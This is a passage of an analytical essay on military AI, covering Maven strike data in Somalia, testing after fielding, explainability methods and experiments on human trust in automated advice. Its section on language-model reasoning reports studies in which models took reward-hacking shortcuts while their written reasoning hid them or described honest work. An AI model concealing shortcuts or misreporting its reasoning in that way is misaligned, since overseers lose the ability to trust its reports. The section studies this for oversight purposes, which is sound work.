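Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

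The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from about 9 of 64 (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five), is weak evidence that the risk increased. If the risk had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about three times in ten.

Any of several other changes could also have raised the number of strikes or the harm from each. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

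Maven's arrival also did not mean that people used it, so some strikes in the "after" column were probably made without any help from AI. Kraus says that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson told Hendrix that it assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered and distracted the analysts. They went back to it only after a Maven contractor came to work beside them, and in one live raid it detected a person in the bushes whom no analyst had seen.

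The number of strikes that used Maven is classified. If Maven contributed to 15 of the 153 strikes, and those were otherwise typical, they would have killed about eight civilians. Even if Maven had halved that number, the total would have fallen by only about four. The comparison therefore could not detect a large benefit from Maven, or an equally large harm, if the military rarely used it. Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The Intercept's headline for the same study, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), is also true, but readers may infer from it that AI caused the rise, which the data cannot establish.

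A low error rate in tests of vehicle detection does not imply a low error rate in detecting enemy vehicles, as one case in the study illustrates. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, a test of Maven's vehicle detection would still have scored this output as a success, because the object was a vehicle.

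Field results are only as reliable as the count of the dead, which is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated that American actions since 2007 had killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces had confirmed five. The gap may widen, because US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). By early December 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year. The military's own engineers can make a better comparison because they can find out which strikes used Maven, but they still need someone to have investigated who died.

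### Testing after fielding

Because no test beforehand can cover everything, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik proposes that armed forces keep learning from failures after they field a system. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Reviewers can reassess the system as evidence comes in from the field, and the people using it can watch for new problems and respond to them during operations.

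Kwik gives two invented examples of failures that careful testing missed. In one, autonomous drones kill several civilians in a month because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from a particular angle, causes the system to misidentify the wearer. Testers had checked regional clothing but not that angle. In the other, officers under pressure write urgent requests to a language model that helps them analyse targets. The model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy, and many of the targets they approve turn out to be civilians. Testers might have caught this by simulating stress, but Kwik points out that people who know they are in a simulation may write differently.

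Kwik accepts that the first deaths in such cases may be genuine accidents. He criticizes what happens next, because similar incidents occur in several platoons. He presents his framework as best practice rather than as something existing law clearly requires, but suggests that on a broad reading it follows from the duty in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

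The approach draws on Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability as evidence arrives. Suppose commanders think there is a 1% chance that the drone has a special fault with one clothing pattern. With the fault, it would misidentify one wearer in five, and without it, one in 1,000. A platoon's drone then misidentifies the first wearer it meets. That error is 200 times as likely if the fault exists, so the odds of a fault rise from 1:99 to 200:99, a probability of about 67%. If a second platoon's drone makes the same error and the platoons share their reports, the probability rises to 99.8%. Commanders learn much less if each platoon records "one civilian misidentified" without mentioning the clothing.

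Some American units already retest their AI. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, a report from a 2024 conference, describes how the corps rechecks Maven every 90 days. When the software labels something a tank, for example, an analyst agrees or disagrees, and the corps compares the results with a 2020 baseline. Its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said the results kept improving, though he gave the system a "C".

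Having analysts check the software's labels in the field is far better than a single test before fielding, but it measures agreement with analysts, not accuracy. If analysts recognise a tank 84% of the time, even a perfect detector will seem to be wrong on about 16% of tanks. If analysts see the software's label first, they may agree too readily. The check Cogbill described also starts from the software's labels, so it will not reveal tanks the software failed to label.

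Routine checks are also slow to find rare faults. If a fault affects one output in 1,000 and a unit checks 200 random outputs a month, the unit will see no example of the fault in 82% of months. Units therefore also need reports of individual incidents, including from outsiders. In Kwik's second example, a non-governmental organisation discovered the mistakes after a month.

The Pentagon has been weakening its own sources of such reports. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department cut key civilian protection staff and scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant may help the remaining staff read reports faster, but it cannot supply information that nobody collected.

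Independent testing is also under pressure from the proposed two-thirds cut to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence act would make that office responsible for ensuring that AI systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". If Congress accepted the cut, the office would have to test each system less thoroughly or rely more on results from the services, which want the systems fielded. Computers can do much of the work of scoring images, but the draft's wording calls for trials against people who are trying to fool a system, which are harder to automate.

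Under Kwik's approach, some of what a force learns comes from cases where the system has already harmed people, and adding staff would not change that. A force can reduce such harm by first running a new detector alongside its analysts without acting on the output. This would provide evidence from real conditions before anyone's life depended on the detector's labels, though the force would still have to find out what the objects really were.

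### When an explanation adds something

More trials of the same kind make an error rate more precise, but they are an inefficient way to find a fault that appears only in an unusual combination of circumstances. Suppose that, in Kwik's drone example, one person in 50 wears the pattern and the fault appears only within an 18-degree range of viewing angles, a twentieth of the full circle. One image in 1,000 will then trigger the fault. By the same arithmetic as before, testers need 2,995 random images to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If they include just one, they will see a single error in almost 3,000 trials and may well accept it as residual.

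An explanation of that one error could help the testers decide what to test next, although it is not itself a measurement. If it indicates that the system responded to the clothing, they can photograph the pattern at 10-degree intervals all the way around. That takes 36 pictures, and at least one will fall within the 18 degrees.

Knowing what a detector responds to is also useful when there is almost nothing to test it on. If analysts have only three photographs of a new enemy launcher, and the detector labels all three correctly, the result rules out only error rates above 63%, with 95% confidence. Evidence that the detector responds to the launch tubes and not to the forest behind them would be a reason to expect the detector to work elsewhere, although the force would still not know how often it would work.

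Explanations add little when testers already know which condition to examine and have plenty of examples. Testers can measure performance in snow, for instance, by collecting pictures of snow. An explanation also cannot replace the trials needed to support a numerical claim. After developers retrain the drone's model to deal with the clothing, the authority still needs 2,995 new trials without an error to claim an error rate below 0.1%. And if the explanation pointed to the clothing when the system had responded to a shadow, the system might classify all 36 pictures correctly, and the testers could wrongly conclude that it had no fault.

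## Whether explanations show what the model did

An explanation that points to the clothing when the system responded to a shadow is not faithful, but there is no reference data that would expose the mistake. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that people can mark where an object is in a picture but not which evidence a model used, since that evidence is internal and may lie outside the object. Researchers therefore have to test explanations indirectly, mostly by changing the input or the model and observing what happens.

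### Heat maps and the harpoon

The most common explanation of an image classifier's output is a heat map, which colours each part of a picture according to how much it raised the score for a label. The simplest method, occlusion, covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. If covering the harvester's pipe cuts the "tank" score from 0.94 to 0.40, the pipe gets an importance of 0.54. A related method, RISE, covers random parts of the picture many times and rates each pixel by the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible. Both methods work without access to the inside of the model. Grad-CAM, which does need that access, calculates how strongly each of the network's internal pattern detectors affects the score, then marks where in the picture the influential ones respond.

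*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence electronics company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a hypothetical scenario in which a submarine crew uses such maps. The scenario is based on mock-up screens and one specially chosen photograph, not on results from a fielded system.

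In the scenario, software scans the view from a periscope and finds three vessels. It labels two as civilian but cannot classify the third as civilian or military. On the example photograph, the classifier gives 28% to "training ship", which the paper treats as more or less civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", which is military. The display warns the officer, who opens a RISE heat map for each label. The map for the civilian label marks the rigging, and the map for the military label marks the front of the boat. The officer zooms in on the front, recognises a whaling harpoon and concludes that this is a fishing boat. Since the boat is still heading towards the submarine, the officer orders a dive to avoid a collision.

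The heat map marked only a location, and a person identified the object there as a harpoon. The model might have responded to the harpoon's shape, to its mounting or to the outline of the bow against the sky. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe the model's "erroneous reliance on the harpoon", which is plausible, but confirming it would require editing out the harpoon and checking whether the 20% falls.

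The maps also leave out a bigger problem, which is that all the available labels were wrong. The proposed classifier can assign only the 20 most common classes in a database of fighting ships, and the paper accepts that whaling boats seem not to be among them. The two leading labels account for 48% of the score, and the other 18 share 52%. Most of those 18 are presumably warships, so the total for all military classes may have been well above the 28% for "training ship". Neither map could show this. The officer looked closely because the scores were low and close together, but the harvester's score of 94% for "tank" would not have prompted the same check.

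### Shapley attributions

Covering one feature at a time can mislead when features work together. If either the pipe or the metal body is enough to produce the label "tank", covering just one of them changes nothing, and both appear unimportant. *Shapley values*, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, avoid this by averaging a feature's effect over every combination of the other features. For a model with *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

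φ(*i*) = sum over every set *S* that excludes *i* of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* plus *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only the features in *S* are present, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. With two features, both weights are one half. Suppose the "tank" score is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.50 with the pipe alone, 0.30 with the body alone and 0.94 with both.

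- Pipe: ½ × (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.94 − 0.30) = 0.52
- Body: ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.94 − 0.50) = 0.32

The two Shapley values add up to 0.84, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither, so they divide all the credit between the features. But the averaging discards information that an investigator needs, as the last two columns of this table show.

| | Example above | Both features needed | Either feature enough |
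|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score with pipe only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Score with body only | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Score with both | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Shapley value of pipe | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Shapley value of body | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

If the detector needs both features, it will ignore a wooden cart loaded with pipes, but if either is enough, it will classify the cart as a tank. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so a unit can't use them to work out which other vehicles are at risk, but it can use the four scores from which they were calculated.

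Exact calculation also takes much more computation as the number of regions grows. A picture divided into 20 regions has more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. The software must also replace each missing region with something, and the choice of replacement can change the result, as it does for occlusion.

### Counterfactuals, training examples and readable models

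A *counterfactual* explanation is a changed version of the input that gets a different output. For example, the detector labels the same picture "truck" when the pipe is removed. The great advantage of this kind of explanation is that someone has run the model on the changed picture, so the result is observed rather than estimated.

If the label changes when the pipe is removed from a picture, that result covers only one edit, and the editing tool may also have smoothed the wheat behind the pipe. A program that searches for the smallest change that alters the label may find only scattered pixel changes too faint to see, which are no use to an analyst. Engineers can deal with both problems by choosing the edit themselves, repeating it on many pictures, and comparing it with a control edit. If removing the pipe changes the label in 45 of 50 harvester pictures, and removing an equally large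 piece of the harvester's body changes it in four, the pipe is very probably the cause for harvesters. Engineers would need to test cranes separately.

Other tools display the training pictures that most resemble the new one according to the network's internal features. For the harvester, these might be three tanks in a desert. They show what the network treats as similar but not why. The resemblance could lie in the pipe, the colour or the dust. These pictures also may not be the ones that shaped the answer. To find out, developers would have to retrain the model without them. A plain search of the training records is less sophisticated but more dependable. It can show, for example, that the data contained no farm machinery, and that finding doesn't depend on interpreting the network.

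The last approach is to use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. MYCIN, a research program from the 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Such an explanation shows what the program did, because the rules people read are the ones it applied. A speed check for ballistic missiles has the same advantage.

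Readable rules are harder to write for images, because no short rule about pixels describes a tank. Designers can instead have a network report features such as "turret" and "tracks", then apply a readable rule to them. This makes less of the system opaque, and an analyst can check for a turret by looking at the picture. But the network that reports the features is still opaque, and it may mistake a harvester's cab for a turret.

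### How heat maps perform in tests

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues published the classic check on heat maps. They replaced a network's learned parameters with random numbers, which destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, recount that some methods produced the same maps anyway. Those maps could not have shown what the model had learned. The result discredited only those methods, and researchers now use the check as a minimum standard.

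*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports favourable results for Grad-CAM maps of a network that recognises hand signs. The maps lost their sharp focus when the researchers randomised the network's parameters. They also did well in a *deletion test*, which removes parts of a picture in the order of importance given by the map and tracks the network's score. If the map is faithful, the score should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve. The area was 0.081 over 200 images, compared with 0.211 when the researchers deleted pixels at random.

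Even these maps are coarse, because each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A vehicle 40 pixels long in a drone image would span two or three cells. A map could indicate that the detector responded to the vehicle, but it could hardly indicate that the detector responded to the pipe.

The result of the deletion test depends on how testers remove part of a picture. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven types of heat map on a breast-scan classifier in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. The table gives the area under the curve for Grad-CAM, where lower is better.

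| How the testers removed patches | Grad-CAM order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Painting them black | 0.347 | 0.355 |
| Excluding them from the network's computation | 0.336 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM seemed no better than chance when testers covered patches of the scan with black squares, but clearly better when the network ignored the patches instead. This is probably because a scan with black squares resembles nothing in the training data, so the classifier's confidence falls whichever patches the testers cover. Poolpol and colleagues consider excluding the patches the sounder method, and their reasoning is convincing, but they tested one task and the classifier was right only 57% of the time. If a contract requires heat maps to "pass a deletion test", the supplier could choose whichever version of the test gives the better result.

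Explanations of aerial image classifications can be misleading. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) blacked out part of a farm field in an aerial image, and the score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. An occlusion method would therefore treat the hidden part of the field as evidence against the label. They also describe a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM marked only one. The method averages each pattern detector's influence over the whole picture, so an object with a strong effect can obscure the others. An analyst looking at a convoy might wrongly conclude that one lorry had produced the alert. Heat-map methods designed for ordinary photographs also often explain radar images poorly, according to *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025).

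Klotz and colleagues cite a review of about 200 publications on explaining models of aerial and satellite images, only 16 of which measured the quality of the explanations. Most of the rest relied on human judgement, which is a poor test because a map can look right and be wrong. If a detector recognises tanks by the ruts around them, a map that covers the tank is reassuring but wrong. An accurate map would cover the ruts and look like a malfunction. For the radar network that identified vehicles from the surrounding terrain, Shaya's method of blanking out the vehicle was a better check than judging whether a map looked sensible.

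An analyst who sees a harvester labeled "tank, 94%" often wants to know why the model chose "tank" over "truck". Williamson and colleagues tested whether heat maps can show this. For each picture, they made one map for the network's first choice of label and one for its second, then compared the 5% of pixels that each map marked most strongly. They tested five methods related to Grad-CAM on four networks and two collections of photographs. Most of the methods marked nearly the same pixels for both labels, even when the labels had little to do with each other.

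This matters for the periscope scenario, where the officer learns something only because the two maps differ. With many common methods, both maps might have marked the whole boat. The scenario uses RISE, which Williamson and colleagues did not test, so their result is a reason to check RISE's maps but does not refute them. They also built a method that removes the evidence shared by easily confused labels, and it produced more distinct maps. Comparisons of maps for different labels remain rare. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds that existing tests almost exclusively measure how the marked pixels affect the score of a single label.

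All these results are averages over many pictures. Like good calibration, a good average does not establish that the map for one particular harvester is right. An enemy can also distort the maps. Poolpol and colleagues cite research in which changes too small to see altered them.

### What language models write about their reasoning

Language models can produce explanations in plain words, and *reasoning models* write out their working, often at length, before they answer. Such explanations are the easiest kind to read, but they are also outputs of the model, and nothing guarantees that they mention what determined the answer.

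Researchers test whether a model's explanation shows what it did by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a well-known 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint that influenced its answer only 25% of the time, while the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time.

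Young repeated the exercise with 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and size did not predict it. Models acknowledged a supposed leak of the answer key 79% of the time, a professor's opinion 54%, and a claim that the model had earlier given the same answer 36%. A planner who writes "the colonel thinks this is a launch site" before asking for an assessment is giving a hint similar to the professor's opinion.

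These percentages depend heavily on the test, so no single figure describes how faithful a model is. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 75% in Young's, which used blunter hints and a different judge. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Reasoning models seem to disclose more than older ones.

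*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no influence. This is a fair criticism of the scoring, and reasoning that leaves out one influence may still describe the others correctly. That is less reassuring to an investigator, who may be looking for the missing influence.

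The final answer shown to the user can leave out information that the model included in its reasoning text. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The word search is crude, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. A force that stores only the final answers therefore discards the more informative record.

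Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good grade without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model left 11.2% of the shortcuts it took out of its reasoning at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

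Over the same period, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem had more than halved. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which went unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which went unmentioned. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages don't indicate how often Gemini's reasoning leaves things out. The run does show that developers can easily make this kind of explanation unreliable by accident.

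Penalising a model's reasoning during training can make that reasoning misleading, but other training methods can too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on openly available models with a common training setting that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The models learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described honest attempts to solve the task. Armed forces that buy a language model should therefore ask how the supplier trained it, as well as asking to see its reasoning.

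Investigators can also test a language model by changing its input, as engineers do with the detector. Suppose a model reads ten files on a building and classifies it as military, citing a recent satellite report in its reasoning. An investigator can remove that report and rerun the model several times, because its answers vary. If the model still classifies the building as military in 19 of 20 runs, the report was probably not decisive. If removing a ten-year-old database entry cuts the number to 3, the classification probably depended on that entry.

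### Which questions each method can answer

For someone holding a wrong output, the methods differ in the questions they answer as well as in how far to trust them.

| Question | Method | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the picture raised the score? | Heat map or Shapley values | Fair on average for the better methods, uncertain for any one picture |
| Why "tank" and not "truck"? | A pair of heat maps | Poor for many common methods |
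| Would the label change without the pipe? | Counterfactual | High for that picture and that edit |
| What does the model treat as similar? | Nearest training examples | Good, but the reason for the resemblance is a guess |
| Did the training data include farm machinery? | Search of the training records | High if the records are complete |
| Which rule did the system apply? | Readable model | Exact for the rule, but not for any network that feeds it |
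| What influenced a language model's answer? | Written reasoning | Useful for leads, but often omits a decisive influence |
| Did a particular document matter? | Repeated runs without it | Good if the investigator has the same model version |

No method in the table can show by itself whether the error will recur, so engineers still have to count the detector's errors on similar vehicles. A heat map that marks the harvester's pipe takes seconds to produce. If the map is wrong, the engineers lose only an afternoon, because they can find the mistake by testing the detector on pictures with the pipe edited out. An analyst with 60 seconds to accept or reject an alert has no time for this test and must decide with an untested map.

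## Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

An analyst who sees the harvester labelled "tank, 94%", with its pipe marked on a heat map, can pass the alert on or reject it. People who favour giving analysts explanations assume that the map makes the right choice more likely. In a 2024 concept note published by the UK Government, for example, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle write that "the human overseer needs to understand how the machine has reached its decision". Researchers can test the assumption by giving explanations to some people and not to others, then comparing which outputs each group accepts. In several such experiments, explanations made people accept more of a system's outputs, including wrong ones. Explanations have helped more when people could check them against other facts.

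### How a better score can hide more accepted errors

Experimenters usually measure the accuracy of the person alone, the system alone, and the two together, with the person making the final decision. If the pair is less accurate than the system alone, the person is reducing accuracy. But accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one lower overall accuracy equally, so experimenters also need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, a study of people managing uncrewed vehicles, calls accepting wrong advice misuse and rejecting right advice disuse.

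Suppose the tank detector raises 200 alerts, of which 160 are right. Accepting them all would give 80% accuracy. Analysts working from the images alone would get 70%. The table gives invented results for analysts who see the alerts with and without an explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted, of 160 | 120 | 152 |
| Wrong alerts accepted, of 40 | 12 | 24 |
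| Correct decisions, of 200 | 148 (74%) | 168 (84%) |

The explanation raises the analysts' accuracy by ten points, and they now do better than the detector alone, but they also accept twice as many wrong alerts. If every accepted alert led to a strike, they would miss 32 fewer tanks and make 12 more wrong strikes. If a wrong strike counted 50 times as much as a missed tank, the weighted total of errors would rise from 640 to 1,208. The explanation is worth having only if a wrong strike counts less than about 2.7 times as much as a missed tank.

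The same explanation can also lower accuracy when targets are rare. The launcher detector described earlier produced 90 correct reports and 495 wrong ones. At the acceptance rates in the table, the explanation would cut the share of correct decisions from 71% to 48%, because most of the extra acceptances would be mistakes. A trial in which most alerts are right is therefore a poor guide to how analysts will perform when most alerts are wrong.

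### Checking alerts about attacks on drones

A recent experiment on drone security found a similar pattern in real decisions. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some experience of AI to check 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. One group saw only the software's verdict. Another had a dashboard of explanations, including which features contributed most to the verdict and what changes would have reversed it. A third could ask a language model about the same evidence. The experimenters recorded each person's judgement before and after they used the interface.

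| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the software's verdict when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own judgement when it was right and the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but the chat group scored only slightly above the 70% that anyone would have got by accepting every verdict from the software. People whose first answer was right usually abandoned it when the software gave a wrong verdict, and those using the chat almost always did. The experimenters had deliberately included wrong verdicts with high confidence scores and correct verdicts with low ones, so nobody could succeed by following the confidence score.

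The last row makes the dashboard look worse than it probably was. If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the first two rows imply that acceptance of right verdicts rose from about 76% to 93% with either interface. Acceptance of wrong verdicts would have been about 70% with no explanation, 70% with the dashboard and 80% with the chat. Some dashboard users who at first shared the software's mistake may later have corrected it, or the groups may have differed from the start. With 19 people in each group and only six wrong alerts, the exact percentages are uncertain. The result is still a reason to be cautious about fluent explanations. The chat drew on the same evidence as the dashboard, but its users agreed with the software slightly more often without deciding better.

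### Book reviews, beer reviews and the DARPA programme

The best-known earlier experiment is larger but less like military work. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose AI models about as accurate as the participants because, in the previous studies they examined, the AI alone had nearly always beaten the person and AI together. In one of those studies, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time.

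On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Accuracy was about the same, 88%, when they also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy either, so the poor quality of automatic explanations is unlikely to be the only reason they didn't help.

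The averages hid opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved people's performance on the AI's mistakes by about 5%, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious anyway. Bansal and colleagues also showed people the evidence for the AI's second-choice answer whenever it was unsure. People then agreed less with its doubtful answers, but they were no more accurate overall, and doubting an answer did not always help them find the right one.

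The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran an explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 that tested explanations on about 12,700 people, including 1,900 whom researchers supervised directly. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Matt Turek, reports that users preferred systems that explained themselves. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

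Turek also lists the finding that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong and particularly valuable in unusual cases, which seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues. If so, explanations would help the analyst with the harvester. But his summary gives no acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs, and it covers many tasks and several meanings of "helpful". In one of the programme's studies, for instance, radiologists looked at example scans chosen to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. That skill would help a tester find the algorithm's weaknesses, but it would not necessarily help a doctor decide whether to believe an answer.

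How people use an explanation may matter as much as its form. Burnett (2021) compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best. Her group then adapted the after-action review, a structured method soldiers use to go over an exercise, to judging an AI. Participants who used it found more of the AI's flaws and raised fewer false concerns than those who did not. Analysts handling live alerts usually lack the time for such a review, though investigators have it.

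### Explanations that people can check

An experiment designed with advice from Australian defence officials produced more encouraging results. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A decision aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the students saw only how much weight the aid gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, they also saw which route conditions it had factored in and their predicted effects on each vehicle. With the fuller information, students were better at telling good advice from bad, decided faster and found the work easier.

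The students could check the aid's reasoning against a map and a list of alerts on the same screen, so they had a fair chance of noticing if it had overlooked something. A heat map highlighting the harvester's pipe doesn't allow this kind of check, because the analyst can see the pipe but not whether long pipes are a good sign of tanks. The aid also worked by explicit calculation, so its explanations could accurately describe how it reached its outputs. This is harder to ensure for an image classifier.

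Even in tasks of this kind, the benefit is uneven. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that in two of their earlier studies, fuller information helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. In another group's experiment, fuller information made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

One reason may be that people read an explanation instead of checking the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked people's eyes as they decided whether to accept an AI's proposed changes to a hospital rota. Participants liked the explanations but accepted about as many proposals with them as without. They looked more at the explanation and less at the rota. An image analyst who does the same will spend less time looking at the wheat around the "tank".

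Unfaithful explanations can also make people perform worse. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Deliberately wrong explanations made them less accurate, especially if they were not experts. In a similar experiment with architectural styles, wrong explanations also made people worse at the task after they stopped receiving the AI's help. These results partly support Wood's warning that explanations can create unearned confidence, though the harm came from false explanations.

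### Cadets identifying aircraft

Experiments on target identification have mostly studied automation bias without testing explanations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their initial answer.

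People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but these rates combine changes to right answers with changes to wrong ones, so they are a more direct measure of willingness to follow advice than of bias.

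Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, and after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

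Cadets thus seem to resist wrong advice better than the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may be responsible, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the survey three years after the public did. The figures also leave out anyone whose first answer was wrong and matched the AI's. Participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Maven analyst sees the software's box and label from the start and has no earlier judgement to defend. Analysts could well accept wrong outputs more often than the participants did.

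The same study reports that cadets rejected right advice 44.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the public. This probably overstates how much good advice they rejected, because the results seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, there should be about 520 rounds with AI advice, and the results cover 516, nearly all of them. If agreeing rounds are included, a cadet who kept a right answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected its advice.

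Cadets did respond to what they were told about testing. They switched 8.5% of the time when told that the aid had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The public made almost no such distinction. An armed force would want its members to respond as the cadets did, provided that the description is true and fits the conditions. A crew told that the tank detector has passed extensive tests will trust it more over farmland too, unless they are also told it was never tested there.

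### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the accidents began with an error in an automated decision aid, followed by a cascade of human and machine failures. The system's tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft both failed, and the army's standard practice was to use the automatic settings by default.

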